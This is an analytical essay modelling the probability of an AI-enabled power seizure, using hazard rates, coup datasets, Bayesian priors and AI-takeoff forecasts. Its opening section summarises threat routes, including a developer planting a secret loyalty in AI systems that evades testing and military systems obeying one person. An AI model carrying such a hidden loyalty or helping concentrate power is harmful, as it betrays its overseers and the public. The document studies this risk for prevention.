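# How estimates of AI-enabled power seizure change with window length and modelling choices

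## From a yearly historical risk to a probability for the AI transition

An AI-enabled power seizure is an event in which one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to take control of a state outside its constitutional limits. There are no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. Analysts can instead start with the yearly frequency of coups or democratic breakdowns, increase it to account for AI, and use the higher rate to calculate the probability of a seizure during the few years in which AI is changing the balance of power. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on difficult judgements that can put the result below 1% or above 50%.

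A power seizure here means a successful seizure of power in one state. Failed plots do not count, and neither do leaders who grow stronger within the constitution. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, nonplus (2026) estimated the chance of a different outcome, that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future. The estimate was about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Either outcome can happen without the other. A general could seize a mid-sized state without gaining any control over humanity's future, while one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate, an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, need not involve a new seizure of any state.

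### Why the historical rate might stop applying

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives the main reason to expect the risk to change. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. Anyone planning a coup today has to win some of them over, and in mature democracies that rarely works, because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. AI systems able to do all these jobs would remove the need for human supporters. A head of state could insist on military systems that obey one person. A developer could build a loyalty into AI systems that testing fails to find, or a handful of executives or officials could restrict the best systems for hacking, weapons design and strategy to their own use. The plotter would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions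 when those could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

This is an argument about a mechanism and includes no numerical estimate. All three routes require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and the two that work through loyalty also require armies or ministries to have deployed it. Forethought also expects opposing pressure from people who want such systems to follow the law, and holds that countermeasures begun early enough could reduce the risk to very low levels. The argument therefore gives reason to suspect that the historical rate will be too low for some period. It does not establish how much too low, when that period would start or how long it would last, so each has to enter the calculation as an assumption.

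### Hazard and cumulative hazard

The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment if it has not already occurred. Rodríguez's *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes, uses death as the standard event but also mentions marriage, births and moves between cities. Here the event is a power seizure. The baseline hazard, written λ (lambda), is the chance per year of a power seizure in one country, estimated from history before accounting for any effect of AI. If λ is 0.3% a year and never changes, the average wait for a seizure is 1/λ, or about 333 years.

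Adding up the yearly hazards over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which Rodríguez describes as the sum of the risks faced along the way. H is not yet a probability. To get one, cut the period into a great many short slices. The chance of passing safely through a slice is one minus the small risk in it, and the chance of passing safely through the whole period is the product of all those terms. As the slices shrink, the product approaches exp(−H), that is, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −H. The probability of at least one seizure is whatever remains:

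P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 1% a year for 5 years gives H = 0.05 and exp(−0.05) = 0.951, so P is 4.9%. Simple multiplication would give 5%, which is slightly too high because a state that falls in year two cannot fall for the first time in year four. The difference is negligible at low risks but matters at high ones. At 20% a year for 5 years, H is 1 and the probability is 63%, whereas multiplication would give 100%.

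The lecture *Rates & Probabilities* puts the distinction in terms of time: *Rates & Probabilities* treats a rate as something that scales with time, and a probability as cumulative and bounded. That matters as soon as AI enters, because an analyst who multiplies probabilities soon gets nonsense. Fifty times a 3% yearly probability is 150%. Fifty times a 3% hazard is a rate of 1.5 a year, which is alarming but coherent: it means an average wait of eight months and a 78% chance of a seizure within the year. So the AI effect goes on the hazard, and the conversion to a probability comes last. (Strictly, a historical yearly probability needs converting into a hazard first, by the reverse formula −ln(1 − p). For 3% this gives 3.05%, and for smaller values the correction is smaller still.)

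### The working formula

The window, W, is the number of years during which advanced AI is assumed to change the risk. If AI has no effect, the historical hazard, λ, stays the same throughout the window, so H = λW. For λ = 0.3% and W = 5, H is 0.015 and P is 1.5%.

The hazard multiplier, m, is the factor by which AI raises the hazard once its effect is complete. Rodríguez, in *The Piece-Wise Exponential Model*, calls this kind of factor a relative risk, the risk of one group compared with a reference group at the same moment. If AI's full effect arrived on the first day of the window, the cumulative hazard, H, would be λmW. With m = 10, H would be 0.15 and the probability would be 13.9%.

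A full effect on the first day is a strong assumption, though. Armies take time to buy things. The change from the historical hazard to the higher one, at a point or over a period, is the break, and a break that comes late or slowly leaves less of the window at the higher rate. Let g(t) be the share of the AI effect in force at time t, somewhere between 0 and 1. The hazard at that moment is then

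λ(t) = λ[1 + (m − 1)g(t)]

The 1 in the bracket is the historical risk, which was there anyway, and (m − 1) is what AI adds on top when its effect is complete. Averaging g(t) over the window gives the exposure fraction, f: the share of the multiplier's full effect felt on average. It equals 1 for a jump at the start and 0.5 for a straight-line rise from nothing to the full effect at the end. Summing the hazard over W years and converting once produces the working formula:

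**P = 1 − exp(−λW[1 + (m − 1)f])**

As expected, H reduces to λW when f = 0 or m = 1, because AI then has no effect, and to λmW when f = 1.

The base case is an illustrative central setting with λ = 0.3% a year, m = 10, W = 5 years and f = 0.5. The bracketed term is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so H = 0.003 × 5 × 5.5 = 0.0825 and P = 1 − exp(−0.0825), or about 7.9%.

A year-by-year sum confirms this. If the hazard rises in a straight line, it averages 0.57% in the first year, then 1.11%, 1.65%, 2.19% and 2.73%, which add up to 8.25%. The total is the same if the hazard stays at 0.3% for two and a half years and then jumps to 3% for the next two and a half (0.75% plus 7.5%). Rodríguez's piece-wise model works this way, holding the hazard constant within each interval and adding up rate times duration across them. *Rates & Probabilities* warns that the simple conversion from rate to probability fails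 when the hazard changes over time. The working formula avoids this problem by adding up the hazard over the whole window before converting the total to a probability, so the shape of the rise affects that probability only through the average hazard.

The 7.9% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0825. The historical record accounts for 0.015 of that hazard, and the assumed AI effect accounts for the remaining 0.0675, or 82%. Most of the base-case estimate therefore depends on two numbers, m and f, for which the century-long record of coups contains no direct evidence.

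### Illustrative values

Each input gets a low, a central and a high value, and every calculation that follows draws on the same set.

| Input | Meaning | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | Baseline hazard: yearly chance of a power seizure in one country, before any AI effect | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| m | Hazard multiplier: factor by which AI raises the hazard at full effect | 2 | 10 | 50 |
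| W | Window: years during which AI changes the risk | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| f | Exposure fraction: average share of the full effect felt over the window | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

These values illustrate the method. They are round numbers, spread widely enough to show how the formula behaves, and neither they nor the 7.9% is a forecast. An analyst studying a particular country would first replace λ with an estimate from a dataset of coups or democratic breakdowns, and would then have to defend the other three values.

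Four inputs with three values each make 81 combinations, including the base case. With every input at its low value, P is 0.07%. With every input at its high value, H reaches 22.5 and a seizure is practically certain, as one should expect for a coup-prone country exposed to a fifty-fold increase in risk from the first day for fifteen years. These extremes deserve little attention in themselves, but they show how poorly a central case can represent the other combinations. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models with many uncertain inputs, where the typical combination lies further from the central one as the number of independent uncertainties grows.

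The ranges are as open to question as the central values. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied several methods of ranking inputs to three environmental simulators and found that the choice of parameter ranges was particularly important whichever method they used. In the table, λ varies by a factor of 100 and W by a factor of 7.5, so some of λ's apparent importance comes from the choice of ranges.

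### How uncertain the result is, and what makes it so

An uncertainty analysis describes how widely the result spreads when the inputs vary, and a sensitivity analysis divides that spread among the inputs, for example by attributing 70% of it to one of them. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues report in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that modellers often confuse the two, and that in economics and finance "sensitivity analysis" commonly means a check on how robust a prediction is, which is uncertainty analysis. For the working formula, Monte Carlo propagation (drawing all the inputs at random many times) gives the spread, and a tornado diagram (a bar chart of the effect of each input alone) gives a rough first division of it among the inputs.

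Newman and colleagues separate aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance and which no amount of data removes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which data can reduce. The 7.9% reflects aleatory uncertainty. Someone who knew all four inputs of the base case exactly would still know only that the chance of a seizure was 7.9%, not whether one would happen. The low and high values in the table reflect epistemic uncertainty about the inputs. When an analyst reports a range from 1% to 50%, its width measures this second kind of uncertainty, and better evidence on λ or m would narrow it.

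So far, the uncertainty has been about parameters, the numbers that go into the formula, but the formula itself may also be wrong. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) makes the usual distinction between parametric uncertainty, which reflects the limited accuracy of the input data, and structural uncertainty, which reflects the limited ability of a model's equations to represent the real world.

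The structural choice most open to doubt is that AI multiplies whatever risk a country already had. Under this formula, a very stable democracy with a λ of 0.03% stays comparatively safe, with a P of 0.8% when the other inputs are at their central values. But the argument in Forethought's report is that AI could open a route that bypasses the loyalty of soldiers, and that loyalty is a large part of why λ is so low in such countries. On this reading, AI adds a risk of its own, which in the base case is 2.7 percentage points a year at full effect. If the stable democracy faces that same addition, rising in the same straight line over five years, P becomes 6.7%, about eight times as much. Varying m between 2 and 50 would not reveal this problem, because the formula would still multiply the existing risk.

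Saltelli and colleagues point out that an analysis does not explore any assumption outside the set of inputs it varies. Elder and colleagues find that most energy studies that explore uncertainty consider only parametric uncertainty. They warn that the most influential uncertainties may lie outside the model, where the modeller can only discuss or acknowledge them. This seems at least as likely to be true of models of coups as of models of power grids.

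### One country, and years that do not affect each other

One of the formula's two simplifications is that it covers a single country. Baseline risks differ a good deal between countries, which is why Good Authority's *where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* (2017) gave a separate yearly chance of a coup attempt for each of 161 countries. A λ therefore applies to a particular state or type of state, and the probability of a seizure happening somewhere is larger than the probability for any one country. Ten countries, each at the base case and independent of the rest, would have a combined H of 0.825 and a 56% chance of at least one seizure. Independence is doubtful if several armies buy their systems from the same developer. If the risks are positively correlated, the chance of at least one seizure would be lower than 56%, and the chance of several together would be higher.

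The other simplification is that each year's risk is independent of what happened in earlier years. With a constant hazard, as the course notes by UWM (2024) explain, the chance of surviving a further stretch of time does not depend on how long one has already survived. Breheny, in lecture notes at the University of Iowa, calls the constant hazard overly simplistic for many situations, and Rodríguez thinks it is probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own. The working formula partly relaxes the assumption by using f to let the hazard change as AI spreads, but the hazard still cannot respond to events. A failed plot in year two leaves the modelled risk in year three unchanged, although in a real country it might frighten the legislature into taking military AI out of one person's hands, or teach the next plotter something. A model that allowed for such reactions would need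 a rule for their direction and size, and there are no past AI-enabled attempts from which to estimate one.

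## The prior: which historical rate to start from

The baseline hazard, λ, has the most direct historical evidence of any input, but credible estimates of it differ by a factor of about a hundred. The worldwide frequency of successful coups since the Second World War implies a λ of roughly 2.5% to 4% a year, while a statistical model of democratic breakdown puts it at about 0.03% for the United States in 2016. With the other three inputs at their base-case values, the coup rates give a five-year probability of 49% to 66%, and the model's estimate gives 0.9%.

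The gap arises because analysts choose different reference classes (the past cases they treat as similar enough to count), define the event differently, and use different rules for turning few or no events into a rate. Together these choices make up the prior. The United States is the worked example because its record is long and coders now disagree about what that record contains.

### Coups per country-year

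The most direct method divides the number of successful coups by the number of country-years (one country for one year). The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised (successful) coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. Calculating the country-years requires assuming an average number of independent states, because that number roughly tripled over the period. An average of 150 states over 81 years gives 12,150 country-years and a rate of 3.9% a year. The exact average matters little, since the rate is 4.5% with 130 states and 3.3% with 179 in every year, which is certainly too many.

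The definition of a coup matters more. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to unseat the chief executive, and they call an attempt successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days. They find 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Assuming the same average of 150 states, the 61 years contain 9,150 country-years, so the rate of successful coups is 2.5% per country-year. The two registries cover different years, but because coups became rarer after the 1970s, restricting the Cline Center's count to 1950–2010 would probably widen the gap.

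Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets and investigating 1,259 alleged coups for which the sources were incomplete. They rejected about 810 of these, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly tried to take control, and 153 that were insurgent fighting. Most of the rejected events had fitted the original compilers' definitions. Some compilers counted only coups by the armed forces, while others counted coups by any organised faction.

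Powell and Thyne excluded 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers that the constitution withholds. This exclusion matters a good deal for AI because one of the main routes in Forethought's argument is a self-coup, in which a head of state uses obedient military systems to override the legislature. Counting all 52 as successes would raise the rate from 2.5% to 3.0%. The seven-day rule makes the rate too high, since it includes coups whose leaders soon gave up power, such as the 2005 coup in Mauritania, after which the leaders organised elections and barred members of the military from standing.

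Counting attempts as well as successes gives 5.0% from Powell and Thyne and 7.2% from the Cline Center, or 9.6% with conspiracies included. These figures are wrong for the working formula because failed plots are not power seizures. But they show that the rate can vary fourfold depending on what counts as a "coup", even before an analyst chooses a country. The counts can also change. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that coming updates would substantially revise their data.

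More fundamentally, a worldwide average describes hardly any actual country. Attempts occurred in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, but Europe had only 12 attempts, four of which succeeded. If Europe averaged about 33 states, that is four successes in some 2,000 country-years, or 0.2% a year, less than a tenth of the world rate. A λ of 2.5% or 3.9% may suit a state drawn at random from the post-war world, but it is far too high for a long-established democracy.

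### A model of democratic breakdown

Instead of picking similar countries by hand, Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, lets a statistical model decide how much each kind of similarity counts. The event is a democracy's fall below a threshold on some rating of political systems. The main version uses Polity, a scale from −10 to +10 on which +6 or more is a democracy. Treisman fits a Weibull survival model, in which the hazard can rise or fall as time passes and each characteristic of a country multiplies it by some factor:

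h(t) = p·t^(p−1) · exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here t is elapsed time, p determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time, the x's are the characteristics, and exp(β) is the factor by which one more unit of a characteristic multiplies the hazard. In the Polity version, fitted to 3,656 country-years, the factor for the logarithm of income per head is 0.54, so a country twice as rich has a hazard about 35% lower. Each extra percentage point of economic growth lowers the hazard by 8%, and each extra point on the neighbours' average Polity score lowers it by 9%. An earlier breakdown multiplies the hazard by more than four. Long experience of democracy lowers it strongly, while a presidential system makes no clear difference.

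The United States is rich, has been a democracy for a very long time by Polity's measure, and has no earlier breakdown in the data. In an article for Good Authority, Treisman estimated its hazard of breakdown in 2016 at less than 1 in 3,000 a year, compared with almost 1 in 25 at its nineteenth-century peak. The 2021 paper gives 0.04% for 2018. By its estimates, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy, and Chile in 1972, the year before Pinochet's coup, was 234 times more likely. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country's hazard to match Chile's 11%. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023), the journal version, still concludes that an American breakdown is extremely unlikely. The figures used here come from the article and the 2021 paper.

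Those numbers all come from the Polity version. Treisman also ran the model on three other ratings, with very different results for the United States:

| Rating that defines the breakdown | Yearly hazard | Base-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| Polity, below +6 | 0.04% | 1.1% |
| V-Dem (expert ratings), no longer a democracy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Freedom House, no longer "free" | 0.6% | 15% |
| Lexical Index (rules for elections), no longer an electoral democracy | 0.00002% | 0.0006% |

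The Freedom House version gives twice the base-case λ of 0.3%, and the Lexical Index version makes a breakdown so improbable that the number is almost meaningless. Treisman warns against taking the exact values too seriously and uses them mainly to show which historical comparisons are reasonable. That use is fair, but the working formula depends on the level of the hazard, and a model can compare countries well while getting the level for the safest ones badly wrong.

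Treisman's own tests could not distinguish an American hazard of 0.03% from one of 0.3%, because at either rate the most likely outcome over two decades is no breakdown. Their results depend on the poor and young democracies, where the failures happen. A version of the model fitted to data up to 2017 placed all four liberal democracies that lost that status in 2019–20, by V-Dem's measure, among the 20 at greatest risk, along with four of the seven electoral democracies that failed. A machine-learning team with about 450 variables had identified three of the four and three of the seven. A simpler version of Treisman's model, using only income and the state's administrative capacity up to 1999, predicted 22 Polity breakdowns for 2000–2018, exactly the number that occurred, but on V-Dem's measure it predicted 19 when 40 occurred.

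### Objections to the low estimate

The first difficulty is that the American estimate requires extrapolation. Leaving foreign occupation aside, Treisman finds that no democracy had failed at an income per head above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years. The United States in 2018 had an income per head of $55,000 and, on Polity's dating, had been a democracy for 218 years. The estimate therefore assumes that the pattern among poorer and younger democracies continues in the same mathematical form. These maximums can also rise. Treisman's earlier article put the highest income at which a democracy had failed at $22,000, and Hungary then lost its Freedom House rating of "free" at $26,000.

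Berman (2026), in *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise*, asks why wealth protects democracies. The post-war theorists who first linked development to democracy thought it worked through social conditions: a large middle class, the prospect of moving up, and political divisions that cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue were allies on another. Berman argues that economic development in the United States no longer produces these conditions. Inequality is higher than in any other rich country, mobility has fallen, and party, ideology and place of residence increasingly coincide. If that is right, the model's income factor overstates how much wealth still protects the United States. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* accepts the link between development and democratic survival as one of the most robust findings in political science, but holds that American experience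 shows that wealthy democracies are far from invulnerable to backsliding.

Treisman added income inequality to the model and found no sign that it raised the hazard of breakdown. Treisman could not test polarisation, having found no reliable measure with enough coverage. The most promising measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994. Berman's argument about political divisions therefore remains untested, and of the factors Berman raises, these divisions are the one on which the United States has changed most.

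Breakdowns also include events that differ from a power seizure. Of the Polity breakdowns that Treisman classified, 44% were coups, 49% were carried out by incumbents and 8% followed an invasion. On Freedom House's ratings, the incumbents' share was 76%. Some of those incumbents seized power outright, but others tilted elections and courts over years with the help of a large party, which is unlike a seizure by one person or a small group. In this respect a model of breakdown overstates λ, whereas the objections about wealth suggest that the model understates it.

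### Zero events or one

Since Treisman published these estimates, two of the projects that supply the ratings have downgraded the United States. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) moved it from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, the class below, for the first time in over 50 years. In this scheme, a liberal democracy combines free elections with effective checks on the executive and the rule of law.

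The scores behind the decision come from V-Dem, which asks experts, typically five or more, to rate each of dozens of features. On its liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 country-years since 1789 show a larger one-year fall. The experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote. An analyst would record an event for the United States if the event is defined as the loss of liberal democracy, but not if it is defined as the end of democracy. The fall is also compatible with Treisman's position. *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a talk summary from Stanford's Europe Center, reports his view that a breakdown is very unlikely but that erosion in the quality of democracy is quite plausible.

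The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, went much further. It scored the United States +5 at the end of 2020, just below the democratic threshold, and +8 for 2021. From 20 January 2025 it scores the country 0, rating elections as still competitive but executive authority as "unlimited", and it records a presidential coup and an adverse regime change. Its separate list of coups includes an attempted coup on 6 January 2021 and a successful one on 20 January 2025. Victor explains in *The US Is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?* that the 2025 verdict rests on Donald Trump's second inauguration after criminal indictments and convictions, and on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity.

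Treisman disputes the earlier part of this series. Polity lowered the American score from 10 to 8 in 2016, citing combative and partisan politics, though it had given the country a 10 throughout the decades of racial segregation in the South. For 2020, it rated the constraints on the president as weaker than those on Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, yet it had not lowered that component for the loyalty screening of some five million federal workers in the McCarthy years. Treisman argues that state officials and courts constrained the president very effectively after the 2020 election. These criticisms cast doubt on Polity's consistency, but they predate its 2025 coding and don't settle whether that coding is right.

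Other critics doubt expert ratings in general. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, a comment on work by Andrew Little and Anne Meng, Treisman (2024) endorses their finding that more objective signs, such as how often incumbents lose elections or evade term limits, showed little worldwide decline in democracy. Treisman suggests that people overrate vivid dangers and mistake common warning signs for strong evidence, but offers no data for this hypothesis. KTVZ (2026) reports that critics on the American right deride V-Dem as "Soros-funded", a complaint that doesn't address its scores. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still describes a strong rule-of-law tradition in the United States, alongside new infringements on fundamental rights.

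The number of events in the American record therefore depends on the coder. Under Powell and Thyne's rules it is zero, because a president who takes office after winning an election has not unseated anyone illegally, and the rules exclude self-coups anyway. Polity's coup list has one. Counting falls below Polity's threshold of +6 gives two, in 2020 and 2025. Under this calculation's definition of a power seizure, the count depends on whether a president can take control "outside constitutional limits" by means of an election and a Supreme Court ruling. An analyst who looks at the legal form will probably say no, but one who looks at political practice, as Polity does, could say yes.

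### Turning so few events into a rate

Dividing zero events by any number of years gives a rate of zero, which isn't credible because a country can go 236 years without a seizure and still have one in the next. The usual remedy is to start with a probability distribution over possible rates and update it on the historical record using Bayes' rule.

If seizures arrive at a constant rate λ, the number k that occur in T years follows the Poisson distribution:

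P(k | λ) = (λT)^k · exp(−λT) / k!

For the starting beliefs, statisticians often use a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)·exp(−bλ). Its two settings have a convenient interpretation. The value a acts like a number of events already seen, and b like a number of years already watched. Multiplying this density by the Poisson formula gives another Gamma distribution, with k + a in place of a and T + b in place of b. Its mean is (k + a)/(T + b). With b set to 0, so that the prior contributes no years of its own, the estimate becomes

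λ = (k + a)/T

Two values of a are common. A flat prior (a = 1) treats every value of λ as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5) gives more weight to low rates. Its advantage over a flat prior is that applying the same rule to either the rate or the average waiting time produces equivalent beliefs.

Government under the present US Constitution began in 1789, about 236 years before early 2025. With no events in that period, the Jeffreys prior gives a rate of 0.5/236, or 0.21% a year, and the flat prior gives 1/236, or 0.42%. With one event, the Jeffreys prior gives 1.5/236, or 0.64%. In the base case, W[1 + (m − 1)f] = 5 × 5.5 = 27.5, so an annual rate λ gives a probability of 1 − exp(−27.5λ).

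| Starting rate | λ a year | Base-case probability |
|---|---|---|
| Treisman's 2016 estimate in Good Authority, taken as 1 in 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.9% |
| US record, no event, Jeffreys prior | 0.21% | 5.7% |
| US record, no event, flat prior | 0.42% | 11% |
| US record, one event, Jeffreys prior | 0.64% | 16% |
| Powell and Thyne, successful coups worldwide | 2.5% | 49% |
| Cline Center, realised coups worldwide | 3.9% | 66% |

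The base-case λ of 0.3% falls between the two estimates that assume no event. Someone with no strong prior beliefs who looked only at the American record, and found no seizure in it, would therefore choose roughly this rate. These percentages, like the 7.9% of the base case, illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

The two priors differ by half an imaginary event, which doubles the estimate when the record is empty (from 0.5/T to 1/T) but would hardly matter for a country with ten coups (10.5/T and 11/T). Accepting Polity's coding of a single disputed event has a larger effect, tripling the Jeffreys estimate. Counting both of the falls below Polity's threshold would raise the Jeffreys estimate to 2.5/236, or 1.1% a year, and the base-case probability to 25%.

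The averages also don't show how uncertain λ is. With no events and the Jeffreys prior, the central 90% of the distribution for λ runs from 0.0008% to 0.81%, a thousandfold range, and its median is 0.10%, half the mean. In the base case, those limits correspond to probabilities of 0.02% and 20%. Strictly, an analyst should average the final probability over the whole distribution instead of using the mean λ. The average is 1 − (T/(T + 27.5))^(k+a), which gives 5.4%, 10.4% and 15.2% instead of 5.7%, 11% and 16%. This correction is small compared with the effect of changing the prior or k.

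The same arithmetic shows how someone who started from Treisman's estimate should react to an event in 2025. If 1 in 3,000 a year was right, the chance of a breakdown within the following nine years was 0.3%, so if they accept that one occurred, it is strong evidence that the estimate was too low. How much they should raise it depends on how firmly they held it. A Gamma prior with a = 0.5 and b = 1,500 has a mean of 1 in 3,000, and one event in nine years raises it to 1.5/1,509, or 0.10%. A looser prior with the same mean, a = 0.1 and b = 300, rises to 1.1/309, or 0.36%. The base-case probability becomes 2.7% with the firmer prior and 9.3% with the looser one. Treisman conceded that a very rare event might have occurred when discussing Polity's 2020 coding, but did not find the case for it convincing.

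### The whole record or recent decades

There is a good case for using only the decades that resemble the present. The Poisson calculation assumes that λ was the same in 1860 as in 2020, but Treisman's model implies that the American hazard fell more than a hundredfold between its nineteenth-century peak and 2016. V-Dem does not count the country as a democracy before 1921, shortly after women gained the vote. The long record also does not distinguish a quiet year from a near miss, although *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* identifies five earlier periods in which many Americans feared for their democracy.

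For a single country, however, using a shorter record raises the estimate. The 80 years from 1945 to early 2025 contain no events, so the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/80, or 0.63% a year. This is three times the estimate from the full record, and it raises the base-case probability from 5.7% to 16%. The increase is perverse, because the discarded years had no seizures and were evidence of safety. Without them, the half-event that the Jeffreys prior adds is spread over fewer years. If the record includes the 2025 event, the 80-year estimate is 1.9% a year and the probability is 40%.

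For the world as a whole, by contrast, recent data give a lower rate. Powell and Thyne record 12 successful coups in 1963, when there were perhaps 115 independent states, or about one coup for every ten states. From 2003 to 2010 they record 12 among some 190 states, or 0.8% per state per year. Starting in 2003 rather than 1950 gives a λ about a third as high. Treisman's data show the same decline. Incumbents now end more democracies than coups do, but Treisman attributes this to the sharp fall in coups and finds no unusual rise in takeovers from within. A registry that leaves out self-coups therefore covers a smaller share of recent breakdowns than of earlier ones.

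The better way to use recent evidence is to add countries when cutting years. For illustration, 25 rich, long-established democracies over 40 years would give 1,000 country-years. With no seizures in that period, the Jeffreys estimate would be 0.05% a year and the base-case probability 1.4%. Counting one event in the United States would raise these to 0.15% and 4.0%. Both estimates are well below those from the American record alone. The one without an event is close to Treisman's, which is unsurprising, since Treisman's model also uses data on the survival of other rich democracies.

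Pooling works only if the United States is comparable to the other 24 countries. Treisman's results suggest that it is, because all 25 have high incomes and long democratic experience, which go with a much lower risk of breakdown. But the United States has become unusual among its peers in the conditions that made wealth protective, so Berman's argument suggests that it may not be comparable. An analyst who agrees with Treisman will start nearer 0.05%, while one who agrees with Berman has reason to give more weight to the country's own record and start between 0.2% and 0.6%. The worldwide coup rates are reasonable starting points only for states with a history of coups.

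For a country like the United States, this narrows the range from a hundredfold to about twentyfold (0.03% to 0.64%). The remaining disagreement matters less if AI adds a separate risk instead of multiplying the existing one. How much it matters compared with the other inputs also depends on how uncertain those inputs are.

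## The length of the window

Unlike the baseline hazard, the window, W, has no historical record to argue from, and forecasts of its length range from months to decades. Some of that range reflects disagreement about technology. The rest arises because forecasters use different events to mark the window's start and end, so an analyst has to choose those events before using anyone's forecast.

### What opens and closes the window

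The natural start of the window for a power seizure is when AI becomes useful for taking power. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, described this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, as when AI systems surpass the best humans at designing weapons, controlling military systems, persuasion, political strategy and hacking. These abilities need not arrive together, or be used as soon as they exist. A company could have an AI with superhuman strategic ability years before any army lets AI command troops. The window for a seizure by a few executives would then open earlier than the window for one that relies on obedient military systems.

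Forecasters of AI progress prefer markers that are easier to define. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several. An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Expert-level AI, which the group calls "top-human-expert-dominating", is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence has a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional.

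The event that marks the end of the window is harder to choose. Technical forecasts tend to stop at superintelligence, but the risk to a state does not end there. The risk might fall only when rival developers catch up with the leader, or when laws and technical safeguards prevent one person from commanding the AI systems, and it may never return to its historical level.

The choice matters even if nobody disagrees about the future. Suppose AI takes over all coding at a leading company at the start of year 0, reaches expert level after one year and becomes superintelligent after two. Armies give it command of weapons after three years, and effective safeguards arrive after eight. With the other inputs at their base-case values, this single history is compatible with all of the following results:

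| Window opens | Window closes | W | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | Superintelligence | 1 year | 1.6% |
| Automated coding | Superintelligence | 2 years | 3.2% |
| AI commands weapons | Effective safeguards | 5 years | 7.9% |
| Automated coding | Effective safeguards | 8 years | 12.4% |

Differences in definition alone produce a nearly eightfold range. Forecasters have the same problem with "takeoff", the usual word for the rapid improvement of AI beyond human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers define the term differently, and that their definitions diverge if the rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems.

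### How long forecasters expect the transition to last

The most detailed estimates cover the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, divided this stretch into stages. For each stage, it estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, then adjusted for how much AI would speed them up. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave an example he only half remembered, in which three years of human work done at five times the speed takes about seven months. Surveys informed the speed-up estimates, but the human-only times were rougher, and Lifland considers them the method's biggest weakness.

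In the newer *AI Futures Model*, the window's length depends largely on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. As AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments, it speeds up AI research, but each further improvement requires more research than the last. If the first effect is stronger, each doubling of the speed-up takes less time than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the newer model's median case, it takes 1.2 times as long if only AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments improves.

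That difference grows quickly. Ten doublings take 3.2 times as long as the first one if the ratio is 0.7, and 26 times as long if it is 1.2. If the first doubling took three months, all ten would take about ten months at the lower ratio and six and a half years at the higher one. The simulations include both patterns. Doublings get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. Growth in computing power, which the earlier method left out, shortens the slow cases.

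With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten, or perhaps a bit more.

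A later update by the AI Futures Project made very fast transitions less likely, because the model now simulates the training runs that AI developers need before they can apply a software improvement. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, then adjusted the time from automated coding to expert-level AI by randomly capping it in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. These caps mean that no more than half of the simulations can exceed five years and no more than a quarter can exceed ten. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead also imposed a minimum of six months to allow for bottlenecks that the model omits.

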